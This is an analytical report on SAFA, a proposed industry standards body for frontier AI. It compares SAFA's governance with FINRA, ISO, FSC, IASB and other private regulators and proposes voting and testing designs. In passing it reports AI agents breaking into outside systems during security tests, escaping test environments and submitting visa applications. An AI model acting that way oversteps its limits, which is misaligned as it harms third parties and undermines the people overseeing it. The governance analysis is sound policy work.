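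The essay is vague on several points that determine how much the proposal would achieve. It calls for independent experts and open-source representatives on the board but gives no numbers, although Hassabis described a board with an independent majority in the interview with Axios. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the period for sharing a model before launch as at least 30 days, but the essay's wording is "up to 30 days", which a company could satisfy by handing over a model two days before launch.

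The essay also doesn't specify who would decide that the tests had become good enough to be compulsory. If the body itself decided, the companies that paid for it would have a reason to conclude that the tests weren't quite ready. Kahn reports a similar criticism from Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who runs the safety non-profit LawZero. Bengio understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a clear and precise plan for making it mandatory, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

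Other heads of AI companies favoured different models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. So when the three companies began to plan SAFA together two months later, at least two of them were accepting a model that was not their leader's first choice.

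Hassabis's idea was popular in the industry. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it was a good starting point for discussion. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposed regulation, preferred it to direct government control.

### How the plan lost its federal overseer

For a few weeks the government seemed likely to take part. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The President had not yet seen the plan, and it was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what the SEC would do.

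The SEC was an odd choice because AI has little to do with securities. Kahn explains the choice by describing the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to supervise self-regulatory organisations. That is an overstatement, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the reliability standards that a private body writes for the electricity grid. However, Congress authorised both arrangements by statute. An executive order could have set up voluntary testing, but it probably could not have made a private body's approval a general condition of selling AI models.

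The administration drafted an executive order, but the plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a more detailed Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg had also advised President Trump against the idea. The explanations are compatible, because officials who already disliked the order could have used the two men's opposition to stop it.

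The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more, according to the sources that 李 cites. If that is right, the companies did not simply escape supervision, because they had asked for it. But the result suits them in one respect, because they can now write the first standards without government officials taking part.

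Public alarm about AI was growing at the same time. During a security test, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and code. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development and for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The three companies had already been discussing a joint body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Trump, however, dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

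The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. This is the firmest public statement from any of the three companies about the project. Reports of the name SAFA, the launch date, the list of tasks and the absence of government oversight all come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. The companies could therefore change any of these details without breaking a public commitment.

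### What SAFA would do

SAFA would be a standards body first and perhaps a testing body later. The working group has four main tasks in mind, according to 李:

- supporting tests by outside organisations before a company deploys a model
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the voluntary promises that AI companies have already made into specific practices
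- setting qualifications for independent auditors and the firms they work for

The third task could be useful even without enforcement power. A company that has promised to "test for dangerous capabilities" can claim it kept its promise after almost any test. If a standard specified which capabilities to test for and how thoroughly, outsiders could at least tell when the company had fallen short.

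Setting qualifications for auditors, a form of accreditation, would deal with incompetence, but licensed pollution auditors in Gujarat still reported false readings for the plants that hired them. The risk of similar misreporting in AI audits depends largely on whether a developer could choose and pay its own auditor from SAFA's list, and no public information settles this.

Members of the working group disagreed about whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests models for some dangerous capabilities. Some members thought it lacked the resources for increasingly complicated work and wanted to add tests to its programme. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn notes a belief that the center had lost influence in struggles within the administration. But a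 private body that took over its work would test the products of the companies that founded it, while CAISI does not depend on them for money.

Membership was also unsettled. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be included in the first round, but could be later if their models became capable enough. Stan adds that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers, so a developer that failed a test, hid an incident or refused an audit might face expulsion, bad publicity or no penalty.

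The choice of leaders might give a better idea of how independent SAFA would be. The names under discussion for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser included:

| Person | Background |
|---|---|
| Sriram Krishnan | AI adviser in the Trump White House until June 2026, earlier a venture capitalist |
| Arati Prabhakar | Head of the White House science office under President Biden |
| Condoleezza Rice | Former secretary of state |
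| David Friedberg | Entrepreneur and venture capitalist |
| Beth Barnes | Founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models |
| Paul Christiano | Board member of the OpenAI Foundation and adviser to CAISI |

Barnes and Christiano were candidates for scientific adviser. The companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive but had not yet contacted everyone on the list, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The candidates include two well-known safety researchers and people with experience under both parties, which would help SAFA's reputation. However, FINRA would not accept a director of a member firm's parent as a public governor, and Christiano's seat at the OpenAI Foundation raises much the same problem. A non-voting adviser would be easier to defend than a voting board member.

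The companies already have an industry association for safety work, the Frontier Model Forum. One person who had worked with it doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new institutions in response to public worry.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, five days after SAFA's name became public, Trump and leading AI companies signed the government's own voluntary accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

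The accord is one page long and sets no penalties or timetable, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Musk, Meta and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. The signatures of Meta and Nvidia suggest that Zuckerberg and Huang objected less to safety promises than to an outside body that might judge whether companies had kept them.

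In early October Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which would coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who knows FINRA well because he led the SEC from 2017 to 2020. The Force had no budget or statutory authority, so it could not oversee SAFA as the SEC oversees FINRA.

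The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027, around the time SAFA's founders hoped to have it running. The members commissioned a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

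Part of the Force's work overlaps with SAFA's. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the Force's vice chairs, is to build a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. The Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. If SAFA wrote separate rules on incidents, a company might have to report the same event twice, under different definitions and deadlines. It would be better if SAFA defined the incidents and the government received the reports, but neither side has announced such an arrangement.

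There is some sign that industry self-regulation may have an official role. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, wrote that Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. It is unclear whether this was the administration's policy or an interpretation of it by the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank whose priorities the article described. Companies can found a non-profit without Clayton's permission, but they would benefit from a promise that the government will use the non-profit's standards, or from an assurance that officials will not treat their cooperation as a conspiracy.

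Andrew Ferguson, another leader of the Force, might have trouble giving that assurance. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, and had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped from their test environments. He was thus investigating two of SAFA's three founders, and the organisation run by one of its possible advisers, while they were supposed to cooperate with him.

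### The charge of a cartel

On 13 September Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian competitor, attacked the plan, accusing the dominant American AI companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needed guardrails but objected to letting those companies decide who could help write them. According to 李, some people in the industry also feared that SAFA would become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models.

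A safety standard can hurt smaller firms. If a full assessment cost $5 million per model, each release would cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue 0.05% of that revenue, but a company with $50 million would spend 10%. The larger company could therefore gain from a strict standard even if it supported the standard for good reasons.

Hassabis's essay, which appeared two months before Gomez's attack, contains a partial answer to it. Models from start-ups and universities would be exempt unless they reached the frontier, any developer whose model met the benchmarks could become a Frontier Lab, and the board would include open-source representatives. SAFA's first assessments would apparently also fall mainly on its founders, and a cartel does not normally place the main burden on its own members.

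This answers the complaint about costs better than the one about control. Three companies would choose the benchmarks, and later members would have to accept them or try to change them. At ISO, firms that hear about a standard late have found it hard to change. A company that joins SAFA in 2028 because its new model has crossed the threshold could have the same difficulty.

Gomez's charge is strongest against the most ambitious part of Hassabis's proposal, a coordinated slowdown. Competitors that agree to slow down restrict supply, whatever their motive. FINRA's rules have some protection from antitrust law because the SEC supervises them, but a body without federal oversight would have none. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported slower development in September, but the plan no longer includes government oversight, which makes a coordinated slowdown legally riskier for the companies.

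### Too much regulation or too little?

Huang thinks the problem is exaggerated. The Straits Times quotes him calling AI leaders' predictions irresponsible and denying that the fear of AI destroying humanity has any scientific basis. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so it would lose money if they slowed down. Meta also has an interest in the outcome because it might later have to meet SAFA's standards. These interests are a reason for caution about both men's advice, but SAFA's founders have at least as much at stake.

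Other critics think the companies would be too lenient with themselves. Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner thought that conflicts of interest were inevitable and that most technology companies lacked the capacity to regulate themselves.

The record of financial self-regulation gives these critics some support. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, discussed that record in an article of 23 September, and Kahn collected several complaints about FINRA in July. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply.

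A newer power allows FINRA to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting used public records of complaints, regulatory action and staff from expelled firms to identify at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding FINRA lax, and FINRA may have had information that changed its view of particular firms. Still, it is hard to explain why FINRA labeled no firms at all if the label was meant to be used.

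These complaints concern a regulator with compulsory membership, a public majority on its board and a federal agency overseeing it. Press reports have not confirmed that SAFA would have an equivalent of any of these. Its supporters can reply that the choice in late 2026 was between voluntary standards and no common standards, since the White House had declined to act. That is a good argument for starting SAFA but a weaker one for leaving it in its first form, because companies used to running their own system may resist giving up control later.

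The objections also conflict, as Black's account of legitimacy dilemmas would predict. Making the tests compulsory would satisfy Bengio but increase the harm to excluded companies, which worries Gomez. Admitting every AI company on equal terms would answer Gomez but give votes to firms that oppose strict tests. A federal overseer would help with both problems, but Zuckerberg and Huang helped to defeat that part of the original plan.

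### Five questions for SAFA

The five questions from the start of the report show how much of FINRA's structure the current plan leaves out or leaves open:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, according to press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes? | A board with more public than industry governors | A board with an independent majority | No public answer |
| What procedure binds it? | It must file rules with the SEC, which invites comments | Regular revision of tests, but no fixed steps for adopting them | No public answer |
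| Who pays? | Member firms, through compulsory fees | Mostly industry | No public answer |
| Who checks compliance? | FINRA's own inspectors | The body itself, with federal agencies and outside auditors | Auditors whom SAFA has approved, and possibly SAFA |
| Who can overrule it? | The SEC and the courts | The federal government, in a way the essay leaves open | No government body |

The unanswered question about votes also matters outside the United States. Stan notes that two days before SAFA's name became public, the EU and 21 national governments asked for international supervision of frontier AI. SAFA's standards could affect people in all of these countries. Kahn compares the possible result to medicines, where many countries rely on the decisions of the American drug regulator. But that regulator answers to an elected government, although only the American one. Under SAFA, a hospital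 in Kenya might use a model that had passed a test written by three American companies, and neither the Kenyan nor the American government would have had a vote.

Industry would presumably pay for SAFA, as Hassabis proposed, but how the members split the bill matters as much as who pays it. If the three founders shared a budget of $90 million equally, any one of them could remove a third of it by leaving. The Bangladesh Accord was protected from this because it had many members and capped what each of them paid, and FINRA is protected because a broker who leaves has to stop trading. SAFA would have few members, and any of them could leave and stay in business.

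Procedure is the easiest gap to fill, since the founders could publish a charter with fixed comment periods before adopting any standard. But the IASB's trustees suspended their own procedure under pressure in 2008, even though public authorities and thousands of investors were watching them.

At first, it would mainly be SAFA's members who could overrule it. Suppose an auditor finds on day 20 of a 30-day review that a new model can help an attacker shut down a hospital's computers. The developer wants to release the model on day 30, and a rival plans to launch a similar one the same week. FINRA can order a broker to stop, and the broker can appeal to the SEC. SAFA's founders have not said whether SAFA could order a delay, or even publish the auditor's finding.

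## Which accountability mechanisms won acceptance, and under what conditions

SAFA has no record to judge yet, but the five older private regulators do. None of them won over everyone:

| Body | Who votes? | What procedure binds it? | Who pays? | Who checks compliance? | Who can overrule it? | Who accepted it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | National standards bodies | Fixed stages, replies to comments, ballots | National bodies' dues, sales of standards | Independent certifiers, for some standards | Its own appeal bodies | Firms and most governments | Few open opponents, but civil society and small firms are often missing |
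| CEN and CENELEC (AI standards) | National standards bodies | Commission request, public enquiry, usually a formal vote | Sales of standards, employers of experts, some EU money | Mostly the companies themselves | The European Commission and EU courts | EU governments, much of industry | Corporate Europe Observatory, some unions and rights groups |
| FSC | Business, environmental and social members, a third each | A majority in each chamber and two-thirds overall | Certificate holders, among others | Certifiers whom landowners choose and pay | Its members | Retailers, many forest companies, WWF | Landowners who preferred PEFC, Greenpeace International, FERN |
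| IASB | Independent experts | Published drafts, public meetings, a supermajority | Governments, licence fees, companies, accounting firms | Companies' auditors and national regulators | Governments that endorse its standards | More than 140 jurisdictions | The United States for its own companies, some European politicians |
| Bangladesh Accord (2013) | Brands and unions, equally | Deadlines for reports and repairs | Brands | Inspectors under an independent chief | Arbitrators and courts | Over 200 companies, global unions | Walmart, Gap, many factory owners, the Bangladeshi government |

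There is little evidence about the wider public, and most people have never had a reason to form an opinion of a body like the IASB.

### What each audience wanted

Voting rights do not reliably predict how widely a body is accepted. The International Accounting Standards Board gives no outside group a vote, yet its standards have the widest legal adoption among the five bodies. Greenpeace International left the Forest Stewardship Council even though environmental groups hold a third of the vote there.

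Governments accepted private rules most readily when they kept the power to reject them. The EU has that power over accounting standards and harmonised standards, and trade law leaves countries some room to depart from ISO standards. Bangladesh had no comparable power over the Accord's inspectors, and its government objected to them until a local council took over.

Unions and campaign groups cared at least as much about what happened after the vote as about the vote itself. Greenpeace wanted maps and full audit reports. The unions in Bangladesh did not consider seats on the new council a substitute for duties they could enforce in arbitration.

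Companies' acceptance depended heavily on their alternatives. A landowner who disliked the FSC could join PEFC, but a listed company in the EU had to use the EU-endorsed accounting standards. None of the five bodies in the table relied on good procedure alone. In each case, an outsider such as a government, a large buyer or a court could penalize those who ignored the rules.

### Competition and openness in 113 programmes

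Five cases cannot show how common these patterns are. Schleifer, Fiorini and Auld (2019), in *Transparency in transnational governance*, examined 113 voluntary programmes that set environmental or social standards in more than one country. They used a database kept by the International Trade Centre in Geneva to see what each programme published on its website, and they separated formal documents from records of what the programme had actually done:

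| Area | Formal documents | Records of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Who sits on the main governing body | Minutes of its meetings |
| Standard-setting | The standard itself | Comments received in consultations |
| Inspection | Names of certificate holders | Audit reports |
| Disputes | The complaints policy | Decisions in individual cases |

Of the 113 programmes, 54 published no records of practice at all. Only two published them in all four areas.

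Schleifer and colleagues combined these items into a score between 0 and 1 and looked for features that went with a higher score. One version gives a record of practice four times the weight of a formal document. For a programme active in all four areas, each kind of record then adds 0.2 to the score, which helps to show how large their estimates are:

| Feature of the programme | Difference in score | Equivalent in kinds of record published |
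|---|---|---|
| Belongs to ISEAL | +0.20 | About one more |
| Has a public authority on its main governing body | +0.13 | About two-thirds of one more |
| Faces about six more competing programmes | −0.06 | About a quarter of one fewer |
| Has an NGO on its main governing body | +0.03 | No statistically significant difference |

ISEAL is an association of sustainability programmes, founded in 2002, whose members have to follow common codes of good practice.

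Programmes that compete for the same producers in the same region seem to disclose less to the public, perhaps because their competitors would also read it. This finding is less certain than the one for ISEAL, because the effect of competition was significant only at the 10 per cent level when Schleifer and colleagues also controlled for a programme's age, sector and resources. In forestry, PEFC improved its procedures and disclosure under competitive pressure from the FSC, but the researchers regard this as an exception.

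The result on NGOs is more surprising, since many scholars expected NGOs to insist on openness. Schleifer and colleagues suggest that NGOs inside a programme may not want to give outside critics material to use against it, or may lack the power to change it. Either explanation would weaken the hope that a few seats for civil society will make a standards body open.

All these figures describe programmes at one point in time, so they cannot show which feature came first. Open programmes may have joined ISEAL because they already met its codes. A very open programme may also have led companies to set up less open competitors, in which case openness caused the crowding.

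### A harsh verdict on forty initiatives

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) is the broadest attack on the inclusive model. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began in a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, spent ten years studying initiatives that companies and civil society run together. It reviewed 40 of them, including the FSC, PEFC and the Fair Labor Association, and concluded that they had failed to protect people from abuse by companies. Its counts show how often the accountability mechanisms were missing:

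- Only 13 per cent of the initiatives that disclosed their main governing body had members from the affected population on it, and in none were they a majority.
- Twenty-seven initiatives had a complaints procedure, but only seven of these published the outcomes of particular complaints.
- Eighteen could discipline their members, and eleven of these named the members they had suspended or expelled.
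- Of the 20 oldest initiatives, five had directly measured their effects on affected people in the previous five years.

Companies and governments accepted these initiatives despite their weak accountability. More than 10,000 companies took part, including 13 of the world's 20 largest by revenue, and 16 of 23 national plans on business and human rights referred to such initiatives. Weak accountability may even have attracted some companies, because joining an initiative that rarely punishes anyone carries little risk. Campaigners were less patient. Several civil society groups withdrew, and MSI Integrity thought the initiatives' influence had peaked.

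Bennett Freeman, who had helped to found or govern four well-known initiatives, called the verdict premature in *Rethinking MSIs*, a series from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic. The founders had meant to supplement governments that could not or would not act, not replace them. It is also difficult to prove that an initiative prevented an abuse. Freeman nonetheless admitted serious flaws in all four, such as the absence of trade unions from the Fair Labor Association's board.

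Freeman is right that an initiative should not be condemned for failing to do a government's job, but this doesn't excuse the secrecy about complaints. An initiative with modest aims can publish the outcomes of complaints as easily as an ambitious one.

### Do people follow rules they helped to write?

Supporters of inclusive procedure argue that it can improve compliance as well as fairness. *Procedural Legitimacy and Private Transnational Governance* (Beisheim and Dingwerth 2008) describes three ways good procedure could lead companies to follow private rules. People who take part may come to see the rules as their own. Open argument may change their minds. And if outsiders can see how a body works and hold it to account, even companies that took no part have reason to trust the result.

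Beisheim and Dingwerth looked for these effects at the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), whose guidelines tell companies what to include in sustainability reports. A working group of more than 130 people prepared most of the 2002 version. Over eighty parties then sent in more than 300 pages of comments. If taking part creates commitment, the companies most involved should have followed the guidelines most closely:

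| Companies | Share with a GRI report | Share of reports claiming full adherence |
|---|---|---|
| All multinationals | 1.7% | 15% of 1,966 |
| GRI's registered supporters | 40% | 32% of 246 |
| Members of the working group | 81% | 38% of 61 |
| Leaders of its subgroups | 71% | 43% of 14 |

The pattern is striking, but the last figure represents only six reports. Beisheim and Dingwerth also assumed that supporters, working-group members and subgroup leaders had similar attitudes to reporting before they took part. That is hard to believe, because a company that sends staff to help write reporting guidelines probably already intends to publish a report.

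Beisheim and Dingwerth's interviews provide some evidence that argument changed minds. Participants recalled that campaigners learned how complicated reporting was in practice, while companies learned which issues mattered to outsiders. The interviews provide much less evidence about openness, because companies were not asked how much it mattered to them. Beisheim and Dingwerth presented the study as a check on whether their theory was plausible, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

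They concluded that inclusion and argument mainly help a body gain acceptance, while openness and accountability help it keep that acceptance. In their example, critics alleged that the FSC's certification broke its own rules, and members could defend it with information that anyone could check.

### Recognition in place of votes

Nine years later, Dingwerth (2017) gave much more weight to recognition. *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative* argued that private regulators had come to rely less on democratic claims, such as the claim that they had included everyone affected.

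Familiarity with private regulation was one condition that helped later programmes win acceptance. In the 1990s the FSC had to explain why a group of private organisations should write rules for the world's forests at all. Its success allowed later programmes to present themselves as one more example of an accepted type. ISEAL membership then helped established programmes distinguish themselves from competitors they considered less credible.

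The other reason is that private regulators had moved into fields where governments already had rules. Two private organisations wrote the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method for measuring emissions, while governments were committing themselves to cuts under the Kyoto climate treaty. The organisations therefore did not need to justify the goal and could stress their expertise instead. Dingwerth cites Jessica Green's count of 119 private environmental rules, in which 53 per cent were entirely new, but only 17 per cent of those on carbon were. The rest borrowed from existing rules.

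Dingwerth's evidence concerns what regulators say about themselves. In 2016 the FSC's website stressed the equal rights of its three chambers, whereas newer programmes for palm oil, cotton and sugar wrote more about their size and the changes they hoped to make. The decline in emphasis on inclusion was not uniform, since the Marine Stewardship Council, another older programme, also continued to report on it in more detail than many newer ones. This evidence doesn't show that the programmes' audiences had stopped caring about votes.

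The theory fits several of the five cases well. ISO and the IASB work in fields that governments already regulate, and they can appeal to expertise and legal recognition. The FSC entered a field where governments had failed to agree, and it offered votes. The Accord fits less well, because private labour codes were familiar by 2013 but the unions still demanded and got half the votes. They probably did so because so many people had just died in factories that those codes covered.

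Recognition also tends to bring new demands for good procedure. After the EU adopted the IASB's standards, it complained for years that the IASB was not accountable to anyone. The WTO's principles for international standards require openness and consensus, and ISEAL's code drew partly on trade law. Similarly, Schleifer and colleagues found that programmes with a public authority on their governing body disclose more information. Governments may reduce the need to give everyone a vote, but they often ask for published drafts, fair hearings and someone to hold responsible.

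### The market for biofuel certificates

Biofuels are a good test of the dispute because the EU recognised inclusive and less inclusive schemes for the same purpose. A 2009 directive allowed biofuels to count towards renewable energy targets only if they met basic criteria on greenhouse gases and land use. Companies could prove this with a certificate from any private scheme that the European Commission had recognised.

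In *Roundtabling Sustainability*, Ponte (2014) compared two of these schemes, using 78 interviews with people in the industry. The Roundtable on Sustainable Biofuels (RSB) used the inclusive model, with elaborate procedures to give different groups an equal place. International Sustainability and Carbon Certification (ISCC) was more commercial. Ponte found that the inclusive model was slow and complex, which left room for quicker, less democratic competitors that were closer to industry.

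*Toward Sustainable Biofuels in the European Union* (2018) also reports that, across the whole market, relatively lax industry schemes spread at the expense of more ambitious ones that included other groups. The number of available schemes grew to 67, of which the Commission had accepted 19 by December 2016. ISCC became one of the two most popular.

State recognition mattered more to companies than inclusion did. If two certificates give the same access to the European market, a fuel company has little reason to pay for the one with the more demanding procedure.

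It did not persuade campaigners. *Used Cooking Oil*, by the clean-transport campaign group Transport & Environment, repeated the criticism that industry governs such schemes. It also pointed out that laboratories struggle to tell whether fuel was made from used cooking oil or fresh oil, so auditors mostly check paperwork. ISCC was the largest certifier of fuel made from used cooking oil.

State recognition began to look less secure as well. Argus Media's *ISCC aware EU mulling certification recognition* (2025) reported in March 2025 that, according to people in the industry, an EU committee was drafting a two-and-a-half-year pause in countries' duty to accept ISCC's certificates for fuels made from waste. ISCC replied that such a measure would have no legal basis. In June, amid concern about fraud, it proposed 18 ways to tighten certification, according to ENGINE's *ISCC proposes reforms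 to strengthen biofuel certification* (2025). In June 2026, both ISCC and the RSB, since renamed the Roundtable on Sustainable Biomaterials, were still on an Austrian list, AMA's *List of voluntary schemes* (2026).

EU rules now also require recognised schemes to include a wide range of groups in their governance, a procedural requirement that the original criteria left out. The evidence from biofuels suggests that recognition can win companies over quickly but cannot make up for inspections that people don't trust.

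### Why the cause is hard to establish

Most research covers private regulators that survived. Schleifer and Bloomfield (2015), in *When institutions fail*, studied two that did not, the Flower Label Program and the Marine Aquarium Council. They attributed both failures to a combination of poor efforts to win legitimacy and an unfavourable environment. Studies of failed schemes matter because a feature that most survivors share may have been just as common among the failures. For example, if 20 of 25 surviving schemes and 20 of 25 failed schemes had invited public comments, these figures would give no evidence that inviting comments helped schemes survive.

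Uneven disclosure also distorts the record. Researchers can study the FSC in detail because it publishes so much, while the 54 programmes that disclosed no records of practice are much harder to assess.

The timing of these mechanisms also makes their effect on acceptance hard to judge. The IASB got its Monitoring Board after the financial crisis, brands signed the Accord after Rana Plaza, and the Marine Stewardship Council created a stakeholder council only after certification had produced disappointing results. If researchers compare bodies soon after a crisis, new mechanisms will seem to be associated with distrust. A few years later, researchers may credit the same mechanisms with a recovery in trust that happened mainly because public attention moved on.

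The EU required the IASB's standards from 2005, four years before the Monitoring Board existed, so the Monitoring Board cannot explain why Europe first accepted them. It might explain why Europe kept using them, but so might the cost of replacing an entire set of accounting rules.

Power may explain both the mechanisms and their acceptance. The EU was important enough to change how the IASB was supervised, and its adoption of the standards gave other countries a reason to use them. In Bangladesh, the brands' orders paid for the inspections and made factory owners admit the inspectors. A body that copied the Monitoring Board or the Accord's inspection rules might gain very little without a customer of that size.

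The word "acceptance" is also ambiguous. *Beyond Black and White* (Gombert and Ruehle, 2024) reviewed the twenty most-cited articles on the legitimacy of initiatives that bring companies and other groups together. Several, including Mena and Palazzo's, failed to distinguish whether people believe an initiative is legitimate from whether it deserves that belief. Mena and Palazzo's article defines legitimacy as a shared belief, but checking its criteria against a body's statutes doesn't show what anyone believes. Counts of members and certificates are also an unreliable measure of belief, because a fuel importer who needs an ISCC certificate will buy one regardless of their opinion of ISCC.

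Researchers could get better evidence by following many programmes from their founding, including those that closed, and recording when each mechanism began and what different groups thought before and after. The closest existing experiment is the randomised trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, but Duflo and colleagues measured the auditors' honesty and the plants' pollution, not whether the plants' neighbours trusted the new audits more than the old ones.

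## Which of these mechanisms AI safety bodies could adopt

Frontier AI is harder to check than a garment factory, where a building inspector can visit, publish a report and return a year later to find the building much the same. Five features of frontier AI affect which accountability mechanisms would work.

Only a few companies develop frontier models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies, had four participants: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An AI body with four members would lose much of its reach if one left, whereas the FSC can survive the loss of a timber company.

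Some findings are too dangerous to publish. Unlike a report about a cracked column, which helps the people who work under it, a report on how a model helped to design a pathogen would also help anyone who wanted to make one.

Developers also release new models every few months, while the IASB normally allows 120 days for comments on its agenda alone, four times as long as the pre-release review Hassabis proposed.

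AI can also harm people who never bought it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. The owners of those systems could not have protected themselves by choosing a different AI product. The FSC's power comes from buyers who can refuse uncertified wood, and this kind of pressure is much weaker when the people harmed are not the buyers.

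Finally, the worst disasters are too rare for a good record to prove much. Suppose one safety system leaves a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and a worse one leaves 5 per cent. The better system has a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years safely, but the worse one still has a 60 per cent chance. It would take more than seventy years without a catastrophe before that record was twenty times as likely under the better system. An AI body therefore has to show its value through tests and near misses, which makes it more important that the tests are conducted honestly.

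### Chambers and board seats

An AI body could divide its members into three chambers, as the FSC does. One might represent developers, another the businesses and public services that use their models, and a third the groups that speak for workers, consumers and others at risk. The body's own assembly would run the votes.

With only four developers, however, two companies could block any rule that needed more than half the votes in each chamber. At the FSC, a company that wants to block a motion has to persuade many others. An AI body could reduce this problem by giving the chambers only questions that can be decided slowly, such as which harms to cover and how to choose the board, and leaving the tests to specialists. Sorting members into chambers would be as hard as it is at the FSC. A start-up that depends on a developer's model might sit among the users and vote as the developer would,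 and so might a charity that depends on a developer's donations.

A public majority on the board is simpler but gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose a board has 15 seats, 7 for industry and 8 for the public, and a rule needs a simple majority with everyone voting. If one public member sides with industry, industry wins by 8 votes to 7. That member need not be corrupt, and might be a professor who hopes for research access or has come to agree with industry.

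Requiring a majority in each group solves that problem, because industry would then need five public members. But it also lets four industry members block any rule, even if the other eleven support it. Two other voting rules are worth comparing:

| Votes needed to pass a rule | Public votes industry needs to pass its own rule | Votes industry needs to block a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 1 | All 7, plus 1 public member |
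| A majority in each group | 5 | 4 |
| 10 of 15 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 of 15, including at least 5 public members | 5 | All 7, plus 1 public member |

The last rule looks best for safety standards because it makes capture difficult without giving industry a veto. But the board could adopt a test that every developer considers unworkable. Requiring the board to answer developers' objections in writing would reduce that risk.

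If the old test stays in force when a vote to replace it fails, developers whose new models pass it easily have a strong incentive to block a harder one. A charter could instead make each test, and the certificates based on it, expire after six months.

Voting rules cannot settle who counts as a member of the public. The founders should not choose the public members, and public authorities could approve them, as the Monitoring Board approves the IFRS Foundation's trustees. Even with such approval, the board could undergo the "composition drift" that the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns of, in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board gradually moves away from the public's priorities. Requiring members to disclose shareholdings and to wait before taking industry jobs would help, but it would also shrink an already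 small group of qualified candidates.

### Published drafts and secret tests

Publishing drafts and reasons is the easiest mechanism to copy, and the body's own staff could run it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) included changes to two of the company's thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for biological and chemical weapons. If an industry body set such thresholds, it could publish each proposed change, answer comments and record how every board member voted.

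The test questions should stay secret, as Hassabis proposed. The body could publish its general method and keep the questions and dangerous results in a confidential annex, which reviewers from outside the industry would check. It would also need an emergency procedure for new threats. For example, the board could adopt a test immediately, invite comments for 30 days, and let the test expire after 90 days unless the board confirmed it and gave reasons. Having a fast procedure ready is better than suspending the normal one under pressure, as the IASB's trustees did in 2008.

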